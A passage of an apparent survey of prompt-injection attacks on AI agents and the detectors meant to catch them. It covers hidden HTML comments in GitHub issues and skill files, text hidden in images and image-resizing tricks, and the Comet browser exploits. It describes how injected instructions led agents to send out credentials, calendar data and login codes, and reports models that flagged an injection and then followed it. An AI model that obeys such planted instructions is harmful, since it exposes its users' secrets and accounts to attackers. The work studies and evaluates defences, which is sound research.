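| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A notice not to edit the section meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 | 2% | A forged note telling an agent to approve an issue |

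About one in 3.3 million items contained an attack. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate scanned only the 4.9 million items with hidden text, it would raise about 49,000 false alarms and find at most 43 attacks.

The stronger model's verdicts were little better. It labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of these, a precision of 3%. The reviewers rejected 830 altogether, which could include people's tests of their own agents, and found that 101 were projects' messages to their own agents. The model had labelled the other 11 confirmed attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing.

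The model made these errors without seeing the item's visible body or the author's history. It had the full hidden text, so parsing was not the cause. Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim. A project's order to its own agent to skip an issue is therefore configuration, but the same order from an outsider may be an attack. Many legitimate notes are also phrased as commands, so wording alone doesn't distinguish them from attacks.

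Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 9 named that agent's real tools or output fields, which an outsider could learn from the project's public workflow files. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to make an agent do something else for the attacker, and 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict. Of the 16, 11 were copies of one issue from a single account. Some attacks may have come from security researchers, since 6 sent data to services that researchers often use to test whether an injection has worked.

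On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read an attack that the maintainers dealt with months ago.

All 2,281 findings were in HTML comments because the program extracted nothing else from issues, pull requests and discussions. Nakibly and Babo argue that this missed little, based on a separate search of two million READMEs that covered more hiding techniques:

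| Technique | READMEs containing it | READMEs with text aimed at AI |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | 88,983 | 105 |
| Hidden with CSS | 14,275 | 1 |
| Invisible Unicode | 1,777 | 1 |
| White LaTeX | 29 | 0 |

Decoding all the invisible Unicode in the READMEs by hand showed that almost all of it was legitimate, mostly emoji, flags, and Persian or Arabic spelling. The only message to visiting AI agents was a request to praise a contributor's work. But READMEs are written by a project's maintainers, and these results may not apply to issues, where strangers write most of the attacks and may hide text differently. Invisible Unicode in issues remains largely unmeasured.

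### Replaying the attacks, with and without comments

Nakibly and Babo also gave the 43 attacks to five models acting as the agents that the attackers had targeted. Each model received every attack twice, once as raw Markdown and once with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total. The models could request actions such as running a command or adding a label, but the test software recorded the requests without carrying them out.

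| Model | Carried out the attack | Pointed out the injection | No answer, raw text | No answer, comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 (19%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, was the only one to carry out any attack. Seven of its eight failures came when it acted as an agent that sorts new issues. Developers often choose a small, fast model for this job because the agent runs on every issue. Each attack was run only once, so Luna's 19% failure rate is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The test also ended after each model's first response, so it could not follow an attack through several steps.

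No attack succeeded once the comments were removed. This was guaranteed, because the attacks were in the comments and the researchers counted an action as a success only if the same model did not also take it on the stripped version. The result confirms that hidden text caused the eight failures, but it doesn't show how well stripping would work against attackers who knew about it and moved their instructions into alt text or the visible report.

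Stripping the comments also reduced the number of items Claude Opus 5.5 left unanswered from 22 to 6. A hidden attack can stop a model from doing its job even when the model refuses to carry it out.

### What stripping breaks

Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a deployed filter that removes HTML comments and other hidden characters from user input before the agent receives it. Such a filter, applied to everything in the GitHub study, would have removed 43 attacks and 2,238 other messages to AI. Some projects would have lost the settings for their AI reviewers, and others would have lost the notices that keep agents away from parts reserved for people.

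Filtering out hidden text would most hurt projects whose agents use it to talk to each other. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on a task, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the task. If a filter removed the claims, two agents could start the same job. Hidden messages between agents rose from 1.9 findings per million new issues and pull requests in June 2026 to 10.1 in September.

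It also creates a new target for attackers, because anyone who can comment can type the same markers. Across 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They found no attack that copied a project's real markers, but they did not check whether the software that reads the markers verifies who wrote them.

They advise filtering by author, removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. This would preserve the coordination messages written by members and bots, about 97% of the total. It would also remove template text that outsiders submitted, unless the filter recognised the template.

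The filter would have to be careful about whom it trusts. Thirteen of the 43 attacks came from the account that owned the repository, including the 11 copied issues, which were meant to lure other people's agents. "Insider" therefore has to mean the agent's operator or someone working with them. Even then, a project's bot can pass on a stranger's words. In one attack, a Discord bot filed a user's feature request as an issue, and the request contained a hidden demand for a backdoor.

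### Hidden comments in skill files

An agent skill is a file, usually in Markdown, that explains which tools an agent can use and how to do a task. Developers share skills and ship them with projects. A person may review the displayed version before the agent loads the raw one, so a comment can hide instructions in a skill just as it can in an issue. However, an agent is supposed to follow its skills but only read an issue.

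Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, tested this with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. They asked each model to format some code using a skill. One version of the skill was clean, and the other had the same visible text plus a comment telling the model to list environment variables (settings that often contain passwords or keys), read credential files and send data to an outside address. They counted an attack as successful if the model's output proposed using any of the three tools needed for this, whether or not the tool ran.

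| Model | Clean skill | Hidden comment | Hidden comment with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No attack | Attack succeeded | No attack |
| GLM-4.5-Air | No attack | Attack succeeded | No attack |

The main defence was a short instruction to treat skills as untrusted, not to read or send sensitive data without permission, and to report hidden instructions. Both models then wrote that they would ignore the comment. Wang and colleagues also blocked sensitive actions in the software that runs the tools, but the instruction probably explains the change, because the test measured what the models proposed.

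The experiment produced one yes-or-no result per model and condition, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The success test was also broad, because one of the three tools only reads files, which an agent might need to do to format code. But neither model proposed that tool with the clean skill, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

Wang and colleagues did not test a detector, but one that screens only tool outputs might never scan the skill if the agent loads it straight into the prompt. They recommend letting reviewers read the exact text the model will receive, or removing hidden content before the model loads it.

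## Images: text in pixels, resizing and metadata

Images store words as pixels, so text extraction returns at most an image's address and alt text. A text-only detector therefore misses words in the image that a vision-language model can read. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeat-After-Me* that text in an image could make all six models they tested, including the current models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, call tools chosen by the attacker.

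### Pixels, alt text and file metadata

Words can accompany an image in three places, and each place has its own route to a model.

| Where the words are | When they reach a model | What a detector must scan |
|---|---|---|
| In the pixels | The model receives the image or a screenshot of it, or another program turns the picture into text | The same image, or the text taken from it |
| In the page's alt text | The model receives raw HTML, the accessibility tree, or Markdown that keeps alt text | The same version of the page |
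| In the file's metadata | A tool reads the metadata and the software adds the result to the prompt | The tool's output |

Image metadata is stored beside the pixels in fields such as the camera model, date, caption and copyright notice. Software that prepares an image for a vision model normally decodes the pixels and discards these fields. But an agent that sorts photographs might run a program that lists them, and the model would then read an instruction in the caption field as ordinary text. A detector that scanned every image's metadata would mostly be scanning text that the model doesn't read.

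Phones often save a photo sideways and record the needed rotation in a metadata field. If the detector's software ignores that field and the model's software applies it, the detector and the model receive the same words at different angles.

Some agents also receive pictures as written descriptions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, lists image captions among the things such agents read, alongside screenshots, the accessibility tree and raw HTML. A separate model writes the captions, and in one attack in the benchmark, small changes to a product photo make that model write a caption that misleads the agent. The photo need not contain any words, so OCR may have no text to extract. A detector that scans the caption gets the same text as the agent, but the best one flagged only 40% of the 94 captions with an explicit instruction and 8%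 of the 204 without one.

### What OCR reads and what a model reads

Running OCR on each picture lets a text detector scan the words in it, but the detector still can't scan anything that the model can read and the OCR program can't. OCR also can't replace text extraction. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that a detector that uses only OCR may miss content hidden in a PDF's underlying objects.

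Vision models differ in what they can read. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, drew 1,000 adversarial prompts in black on white at twelve font sizes and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. The table shows the share of prompts each model complied with.

| Model | 6 pixels | 8 pixels | 10 pixels | Highest at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
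| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 48.2% |

With 6-pixel text, Qwen3-VL still complied at half its highest rate, while Claude's rate fell to about a twentieth of its peak. Rotating the text by 90 degrees cut Mistral's compliance rate from 74.5% to 39.9% and Qwen3-VL's from 43.4% to 18.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 6.0% to 4.8%. Halving the contrast made little difference to any of the models. An OCR program's limits are unlikely to match those of the model it protects.

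These rates depend on both whether a model could read the text and whether it would comply. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*. They planted commands in documents, turned the documents into page images, and asked models either to answer a question about the document or to transcribe the planted passage. Of the commands to add a line to the answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 91% and carried out 38%, while GPT-5-nano transcribed 52% and carried out none. A model's failure to obey an instruction in an image is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't read the instruction.

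The same study compared OCR text with page images. Qwen3-VL-8B received commands to add a line to its answer or change the answer's format. It followed 71% of them when it read the original text, 42% when it read OCR transcripts of the pages, and 1% when it read the page images. Correcting the OCR errors inside the command helped the model copy the attacker's string exactly but had little effect on how often it obeyed. On cleanly printed pages, then, OCR preserved enough of the command for a model to act on it, and probably enough for a detector to recognise it.

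Despite those figures, page images are not a safe way to give a model a document. The same model still carried out 78% of the commands in page images that told it to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. When Liu, Xu and colleagues allowed up to eight differently worded commands per document, most of the protection against the other two kinds of command disappeared.

OCR seems to serve detectors much less well on busy web pages. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the injected text itself. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same detectors the text that DeepSeek-OCR recovered from screenshots of the same attacks. The attacks included EIA, which adds a faint form element to a page, and WASP, which posts instructions on a forum or code-hosting site.

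| Detector | Attack | Recall on the injected text | Recall on OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | EIA | 100% | 55% |
| DataSentinel | EIA | 98% | 2% |
| PromptArmor | EIA | 92% | 39% |
| PromptArmor | WASP | 61% | 38% |

OCR errors are only one possible reason for the drop. A screenshot also contains the rest of the page, so the detectors had to find the instruction among menus, prices and comments. The two studies may also have used different versions of the benchmark, since one reports 2,185 malicious images and the other 2,022. OCR was also slow, averaging 79 seconds per image.

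### Faint text in Comet's screenshots

Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a page could pass instructions to Comet's assistant through this feature. Their test page contained an image with faint light-blue text on a yellow background, which a person would easily overlook. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant received the text and used its browser tools to follow the instructions.

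The colours that web standards call "light blue" and "yellow" have a contrast ratio of about 1.4, far below the 4.5 recommended for ordinary text, though the exact shades on the test page may have differed. Faint text generally has less effect on models, but it can still work. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025), an attack on the largest LLaVA model succeeded 69% of the time with fully opaque text and 25% of the time at a quarter of that opacity.

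Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet ran OCR on the screenshot and passed the result to the model with the user's question, but they could not confirm this because the browser's code is not public. If it did, a detector placed after the OCR step would have received the instruction as text, but if the model read the pixels directly, there was no text version for a detector to scan.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Its disclosure timeline records no fix.

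### How resizing changes a picture

Many systems shrink large images before a model receives them. The detector or the user may then have the full-size picture while the model has a smaller one with different content.

The small example below shows how this can happen. Each number is a pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The software shrinks a 6 × 6 image to 2 × 2 by keeping only the middle pixel of each 3 × 3 block.

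$$
\begin{pmatrix}
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200\\
200 & 40 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200\\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200\\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200\\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 40 & 200\\
200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200 & 200
\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix}
40 & 200\\
200 & 40
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The large image is pale grey with two dark specks, which make up 6% of its pixels. Half of the small image is dark. In a picture with millions of pixels, the pixels that the software keeps when it shrinks the picture could spell out words.

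The result also depends on the resizing method. If the software averaged each block instead, the two dark pixels would each become (8 × 200 + 40) / 9 ≈ 182 and would barely stand out from the 200 beside them. A detector that shrinks images by averaging could therefore miss a pattern that is plain to a model whose software keeps single pixels, even if both shrink images to the same size.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks of this kind on Google's Gemini CLI, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. These products resized images with more elaborate methods than the one in the example. Bicubic scaling, for instance, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others,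 so a few pixels can still dominate the result. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, so the researchers had to work out which version each product used before an attack would work. A defender who wants to reproduce the resized image the model receives needs the same information.

In the Gemini CLI test, the user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture. The reduced copy contained an instruction, and the model followed it by emailing data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the reduced image. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would have checked a different version from the one the model read.

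The calendar attack also needed a setting that let the model use connected tools without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits says this setting was on by default in Zapier, the service that connected the tools. According to AllMind, a market-news site, Google replied that its own default configuration was not vulnerable and that the risk arose only if a user manually disabled safeguards. This account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Trail of Bits' description of the defaults. Trail of Bits reported no fix from any vendor. The abstract of a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), again lists Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, and describes extending the work to other processing steps, including dithering and changes to audio.

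Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, always showing the user what the model will receive, and requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### How far an image has to shrink

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied a different effect in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 pictures of busy textures, such as woven fabric and dense leaves, with words worked into the pattern as large, coarse shapes. Shrinking such a picture blurs away the fine texture and leaves the shapes. The researchers counted a success when a model reported the words in a smaller copy but not in the 512 × 512 pixel version.

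| Size of the smaller copy | Average success on four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The effect is strong only when the image becomes very small. Zhao and colleagues shrank the pictures as a stress test and did not establish that any service reduces images to 64 pixels. Only models judged legibility, so people might notice the words at full size. In a separate test, two web agents noticed the hidden instruction in 68% and 30% of runs but acted on it in only about 4%. An attacker who can repeatedly query the target may do better. *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5% success across several scaling factors for images adjusted in response to the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for fixed ones.

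Averaging the pixels does not remove the words, because they are coarse shapes. In tests on 100 images, Zhao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 67% of the time with averaging and 68% with no defence. They therefore built ScaleGuard, which reads one full-size view of the image and nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects the image if the small views consistently contain text that the large one lacks. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 clean ones, and cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attack was trained for one round to evade it, ScaleGuard still cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. However, with only 70 clean images tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 4%, and the detector has to read every image ten times.

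### SnapGuard and its contrast step

Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard for agents that work only from screenshots. It makes two checks and needs no large vision model.

SnapGuard's first check measures how much edge sharpness varies across the picture. Du and colleagues argue that malicious content tends to smooth out this variation, so SnapGuard treats a score below 4,450 as suspicious. Two clean examples scored about 17,000, and two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. The score does not measure the meaning of the page, and a plain page with a lot of empty space might also score low.

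The second check runs OCR twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy with altered contrast, and searches the combined text for phrases typical of attacks, such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link. To make the copy, SnapGuard inverts only the pixels that are nearly white. For a grey pixel of brightness $v$:

$$
I(v) =
\begin{cases}
255 - v & \text{if } v > 240\\
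v & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The formula determines which faint text the step can bring out.

| Background | Text | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 255 | Very pale grey, 235 | 20 | 235 |
| White, 255 | Almost white, 250 | 5 | 5 |
| White, 255 | Black, 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Mid-grey, 150 | Slightly darker grey, 140 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard yellow, 226 | Standard light blue, 205 | 21 | 21 |

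The step works when the text and the background fall on opposite sides of 240. Otherwise the gap between them stays the same, because SnapGuard inverts both if they are above the threshold and neither if they are below it. Black text on white disappears from the altered copy, so SnapGuard also needs the original. The last row uses the brightness of the two standard colours mentioned earlier. If Brave's test page used similar shades, the contrast step would not have helped SnapGuard read the text, though OCR might have read it without that step. Neither SnapGuard nor a model working from the same screenshot can read text in exactly the background's colour.

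Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 948 harmless and 2,185 malicious images from eight attack configurations. It averaged 66% recall and a 9% false-positive rate, with an F1 of 0.75. Without the contrast step, recall fell to 57% and F1 to 0.64. SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, almost all of it on OCR. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, took 14.5 seconds. Its recall was lower, at 55%, but its false-positive rate rounded to zero.

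SnapGuard's 9% false-positive rate is the mean of 4% on individual pictures and 14% on screenshots, which are what it is meant to check. If false alarms were independent, an agent that took ten screenshots during a task would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. Recall also varied by attack, from 82% for one set of malicious pop-ups and messages to 13% for screenshots containing subtly altered product photos. SnapGuard flagged clean screenshots about as often as the altered ones, so it had no real ability to detect that attack.

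A trained classifier can do better on familiar material. Zhang and colleagues' screenshot detector reached an F1 of 0.933 on their own benchmark. For some attacks, a screenshot is a better input than text. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged 75% of screenshots with malicious pop-ups, while the best single text detector flagged 1% of the text from the same attack. Text was the better input for EIA's faint form elements. PromptGuard flagged all the injected text that contained explicit instructions, while GPT-4o flagged 78% of the screenshots.

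## Browsing agents: several views of one page

A browsing agent carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and moving between pages. At each step it receives an observation of the current page, which often combines several of the formats described so far. Liu and colleagues list six formats that web agents use: a screenshot, a screenshot with numbered boxes around everything clickable, a text list of those boxes, the page's images with captions, the accessibility tree, and raw HTML. An agent built into a browser may also receive the titles and addresses of open tabs and the results of tools such as email search.

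An attacker can put an instruction in any of these channels, and a detector that scans only one leaves the others unchecked. The table shows which channels each attack in WAInjectBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, can affect.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | List of clickable elements | Raw HTML | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VWA-Adv | Subtle changes to a product photo | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
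| EIA | A faint form element | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pop-up | A pop-up window | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| WASP | A forum post or code-hosting issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebInject | Subtle changes to the page's pixels | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| VPI | Pop-ups, emails or messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The "No" for pop-ups in raw HTML is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues added the pop-ups by editing the pages' source code. All six attacks affect the screenshot, but a detector that scans it may still miss them. None of the five image detectors in the benchmark flagged more than 6% of WebInject's screenshots.

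Developers combine channels because each one omits something the agent needs. *Building Browser Agents* explains that an agent using only the accessibility tree can click something behind an open dialog, since the tree may not show which element is on top. An agent using only screenshots often misses small targets, such as the days in a calendar. Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a canvas, an area of pixels with no separate elements for the tree to list. A detector that scans only the tree could miss an instruction drawn on the canvas that the agent reads in a screenshot.

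### A hidden Reddit comment in Comet

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described an attack on Perplexity's browser Comet through page text. When a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's words from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib's report on Comet's screenshots followed two months later.

In their demonstration, the instructions were in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. The user opened the post and clicked the summary button. The assistant then copied the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, requested a login code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, which gave the attacker enough to take over the account.

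The mismatch here was between what the person saw and what the model read, and Chaikin and Sahib mention no detector. A detector scanning the page text would have received the instructions, while one scanning a screenshot would have received only the cover. That page was the only place a detector could have caught the attack, because the account page and the inbox contained nothing malicious.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, but after publication Brave learned that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack.

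### What developers report

Also in August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported results for an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the extension in a mode that skips most requests for confirmation. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

A separate set covered four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields hidden in the page's structure and instructions in a tab's title or address. A detector that scanned only the body of the page would miss instructions in a tab title, even if it handled hidden text well. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic changed several things at once, including the system prompt, a list of blocked sites and experimental classifiers, so the result doesn't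 show which change stopped the attacks. The post also doesn't include the number of attempts for this set.

For the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested the extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards had roughly halved the success rate in the first tests but made little difference here. Anthropic says its classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context window, including hidden text and manipulated images. If the classifiers receive that content in the same form as the model, the remaining successful attacks used content that was scanned but misjudged.

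Developers reported further gains in 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 lists browser use among the areas where resistance to injection improved most. According to The Decoder, the card gives a success rate of 0% for browser attacks across 129 scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-5.6, direct injections rarely worked, but those arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

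These figures measure how well a product or model resists attack, so they can't show whether a detector received the right input. Zero successes in 129 scenarios, if each counts as one trial, would also be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

### How BrowseSafe++ was built

Perplexity has since worked with university researchers on two public benchmarks for detectors. The first, BrowseSafe, contains 14,719 HTML pages. Zhang and colleagues wrote its attacks for the benchmark, putting some in hidden elements and working others into the visible text. They also gave both the malicious and the clean pages harmless material that resembles an attack, so that a detector could not succeed by reacting to suspicious markup.

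BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, contains 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one has an injection, and each page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Most of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browsing agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from BrowseSafe.

Zhang and colleagues began with pages that the agent's classifier had flagged, plus a sample that matched 25 text patterns. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twice each whether a page contained a working injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. To protect privacy, a model then rewrote everything on the page except the injection. Software converted the page's HTML into the other three formats, and another model checked that the injection appeared in all four and that the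 clean copy looked harmless in each. If a pair failed, the researchers moved the injection elsewhere and tried again, up to three times.

| Stage | From live websites | From BrowseSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pages | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| Judged to contain an injection | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| Rewritten and approved | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| Passed the check of all four views | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| Passed the final checks | 32,187 | 6,488 |

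The selection favours injections that models can already recognise. If the agent's classifier, the text patterns or the three judges missed an attack, it was left out of the benchmark. One of the judges, GPT-5.5, was also among the detectors that Zhang and colleagues later tested, which may inflate its measured recall.

### Detector scores by view

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on 9,175 of the pairs, showing each detector one version of one page at a time. Sixteen of the detectors were existing models, nearly all general-purpose ones given a prompt that described the task. The researchers also trained two small detectors of their own, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on the other 29,500 pairs. One reads the three text formats and the other reads screenshots.

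| Detector | F1, HTML | F1, Markdown | F1, accessibility tree | False-positive rates in the three views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 93.26 | 92.98 | 1.35–7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 | 13.82–15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 88.96 | 89.67 | 19.13–21.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 90.07 | 90.74 | 17.50–22.71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 84.89 | 84.44 | 3.77–4.84% |
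| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.19 | 70.11 | 70.63 | 14.84–34.95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 26.15 | 23.39 | 1.41–6.45% |

BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 was about five points lower on Markdown and the accessibility tree than on HTML, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. GPT-5.5 ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but below it on Markdown and the tree. An operator who picks a detector by its HTML scores may therefore choose the wrong one for an agent that reads Markdown.

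BrowseSafe-Guard leads partly because it was trained on pages from the same pipeline, while the prompted models were not. The paired design stops it from relying on which topics or layouts go with attacks, but another shortcut may remain. On an attacked page, the injection is the only passage that a model has not rewritten, so a trained detector could learn to spot text whose style differs from its surroundings.

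The loss of 14 to 16 points of recall on Markdown applied to injections that claimed a user preference, advertised a tool or gave the agent a new role. The loss was only 4 points for attacks that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, so changing the format seems to affect detection of blunt wording less. A little of the loss may come from the test itself, because Zhang and colleagues cut the Markdown given to the prompted models at 40,000 characters. On a very long page, this could have removed the injection from the Markdown version only.

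### Counting a flag in any view

A detector can catch an attack in one format and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B's recall was 73.70% in its best text format and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three formats counted as a detection. Of the attacks it caught, it flagged 18.49% in only one format. Combining formats in the same way raised DeepSeek V3.1's recall by 9.38 percentage points.

False alarms add up too. GPT-OSS flagged 30% of harmless pages in HTML, 15% in Markdown and 35% in the accessibility tree. Under the any-view rule, its false-positive rate could not be below 35%, and it would be about 61% if the errors in the three formats were independent:

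$$1 - (1 - 0.3034)(1 - 0.1484)(1 - 0.3495) \approx 0.61$$

Some of the gain in recall may also come from asking the model three times. A model that answers inconsistently would catch more attacks in three readings of the same text than in one, so a fair comparison would give it three tries at a single format.

### Screenshots

The screenshot test used the second BrowseSafe-Guard detector and four other models.

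| Detector | F1 on screenshots | False-positive rate | Best F1 on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot version | 93.32 | 6.08% | 98.29 (text version) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.70 | 28.08% | 83.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.81 | 33.83% | 73.90 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.53 | 6.72% | 78.43 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 34.46 | 12.47% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 nano lost more than half its score on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost less than 5 points. A detector's results on text are therefore a poor guide to how well it will screen an agent that works from screenshots. The test didn't include the strongest prompted models on text, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how well the best current models handle screenshots.

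### The missing blind spots

Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs whose injection appeared in all four views, so the detectors' scores measure sensitivity to format and exclude cases where the detector never receives the injection. This makes $c$, the share of injections present in the scanned view, equal to 1, except for any injections lost when long Markdown pages were cut. The benchmark estimates $r$, the detector's recall on what it receives. A detector that scans screenshots while its agent reads HTML could score 93 on this benchmark and still miss every instruction in an HTML comment.

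This rule may have removed many pairs. At the stage that included the four-view check, the benchmark lost 14,531 of its 48,092 pairs from live websites (30%), but only 5% of those from BrowseSafe. Some failed because the clean copy looked suspicious, and Zhang and colleagues do not break down the failures by reason. But if many failed because the injection disappeared in one of the formats, blind spots are common among real attacks, and the benchmark discarded the pages best suited to measuring them. Other pairs passed only after the injection was moved.

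The labels raise a further doubt because they place 246 injections in HTML comments, 486 in hidden form fields, 712 in data attributes and 586 in hidden text, together about 5% of the benchmark. Browsers don't normally display any of these, so they should not appear in a screenshot. The labels may describe where an injection was before it was moved, or the model that checked the views may have passed some pages by mistake. In the second case, the benchmark still contains a few real blind spots, which are counted as ordinary misses.

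### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Fifteen of the models were also tested as agents. Each received a user's task and an attacked page, with tools to open addresses, send email, submit forms and save notes. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had followed the injection, and found 11,035 cases where it had. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the model acting as the agent had flagged the same injection when it classified the Markdown version of the page.

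Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. The figure was 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, 12.66% for Claude Fable 5.1, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

These rates are higher than the near-zero figures from developers, which may be partly because "following" was defined broadly. GPT-5.4 was instructed to count any movement towards the injected request, such as adopting a tone or format that only the injection had asked for. The agents' prompt also told them to finish the work without pausing for confirmation. In a stricter test, where the attacker's whole goal had to be met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks.

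Across all injections, the models' average recall on Markdown, calculated from the published scores, was about 78%, only slightly higher than the 74.15%. The comparison is rough because some models followed far more injections than others, but it suggests that the models flagged attacks they followed nearly as often as attacks they resisted. Being able to recognise an injection when asked seems to have given them little protection when they had a task to finish.

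The same model can be a useful detector in a separate call that only classifies the page, provided that it reads the right text and other software acts on its verdict. Blocking every flagged page would have prevented about three-quarters of the cases in which a model followed injected instructions. It would also have blocked many harmless pages, including 21% of the harmless Markdown pages when Sonnet 5 was the detector.

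### A guarded agent under attack

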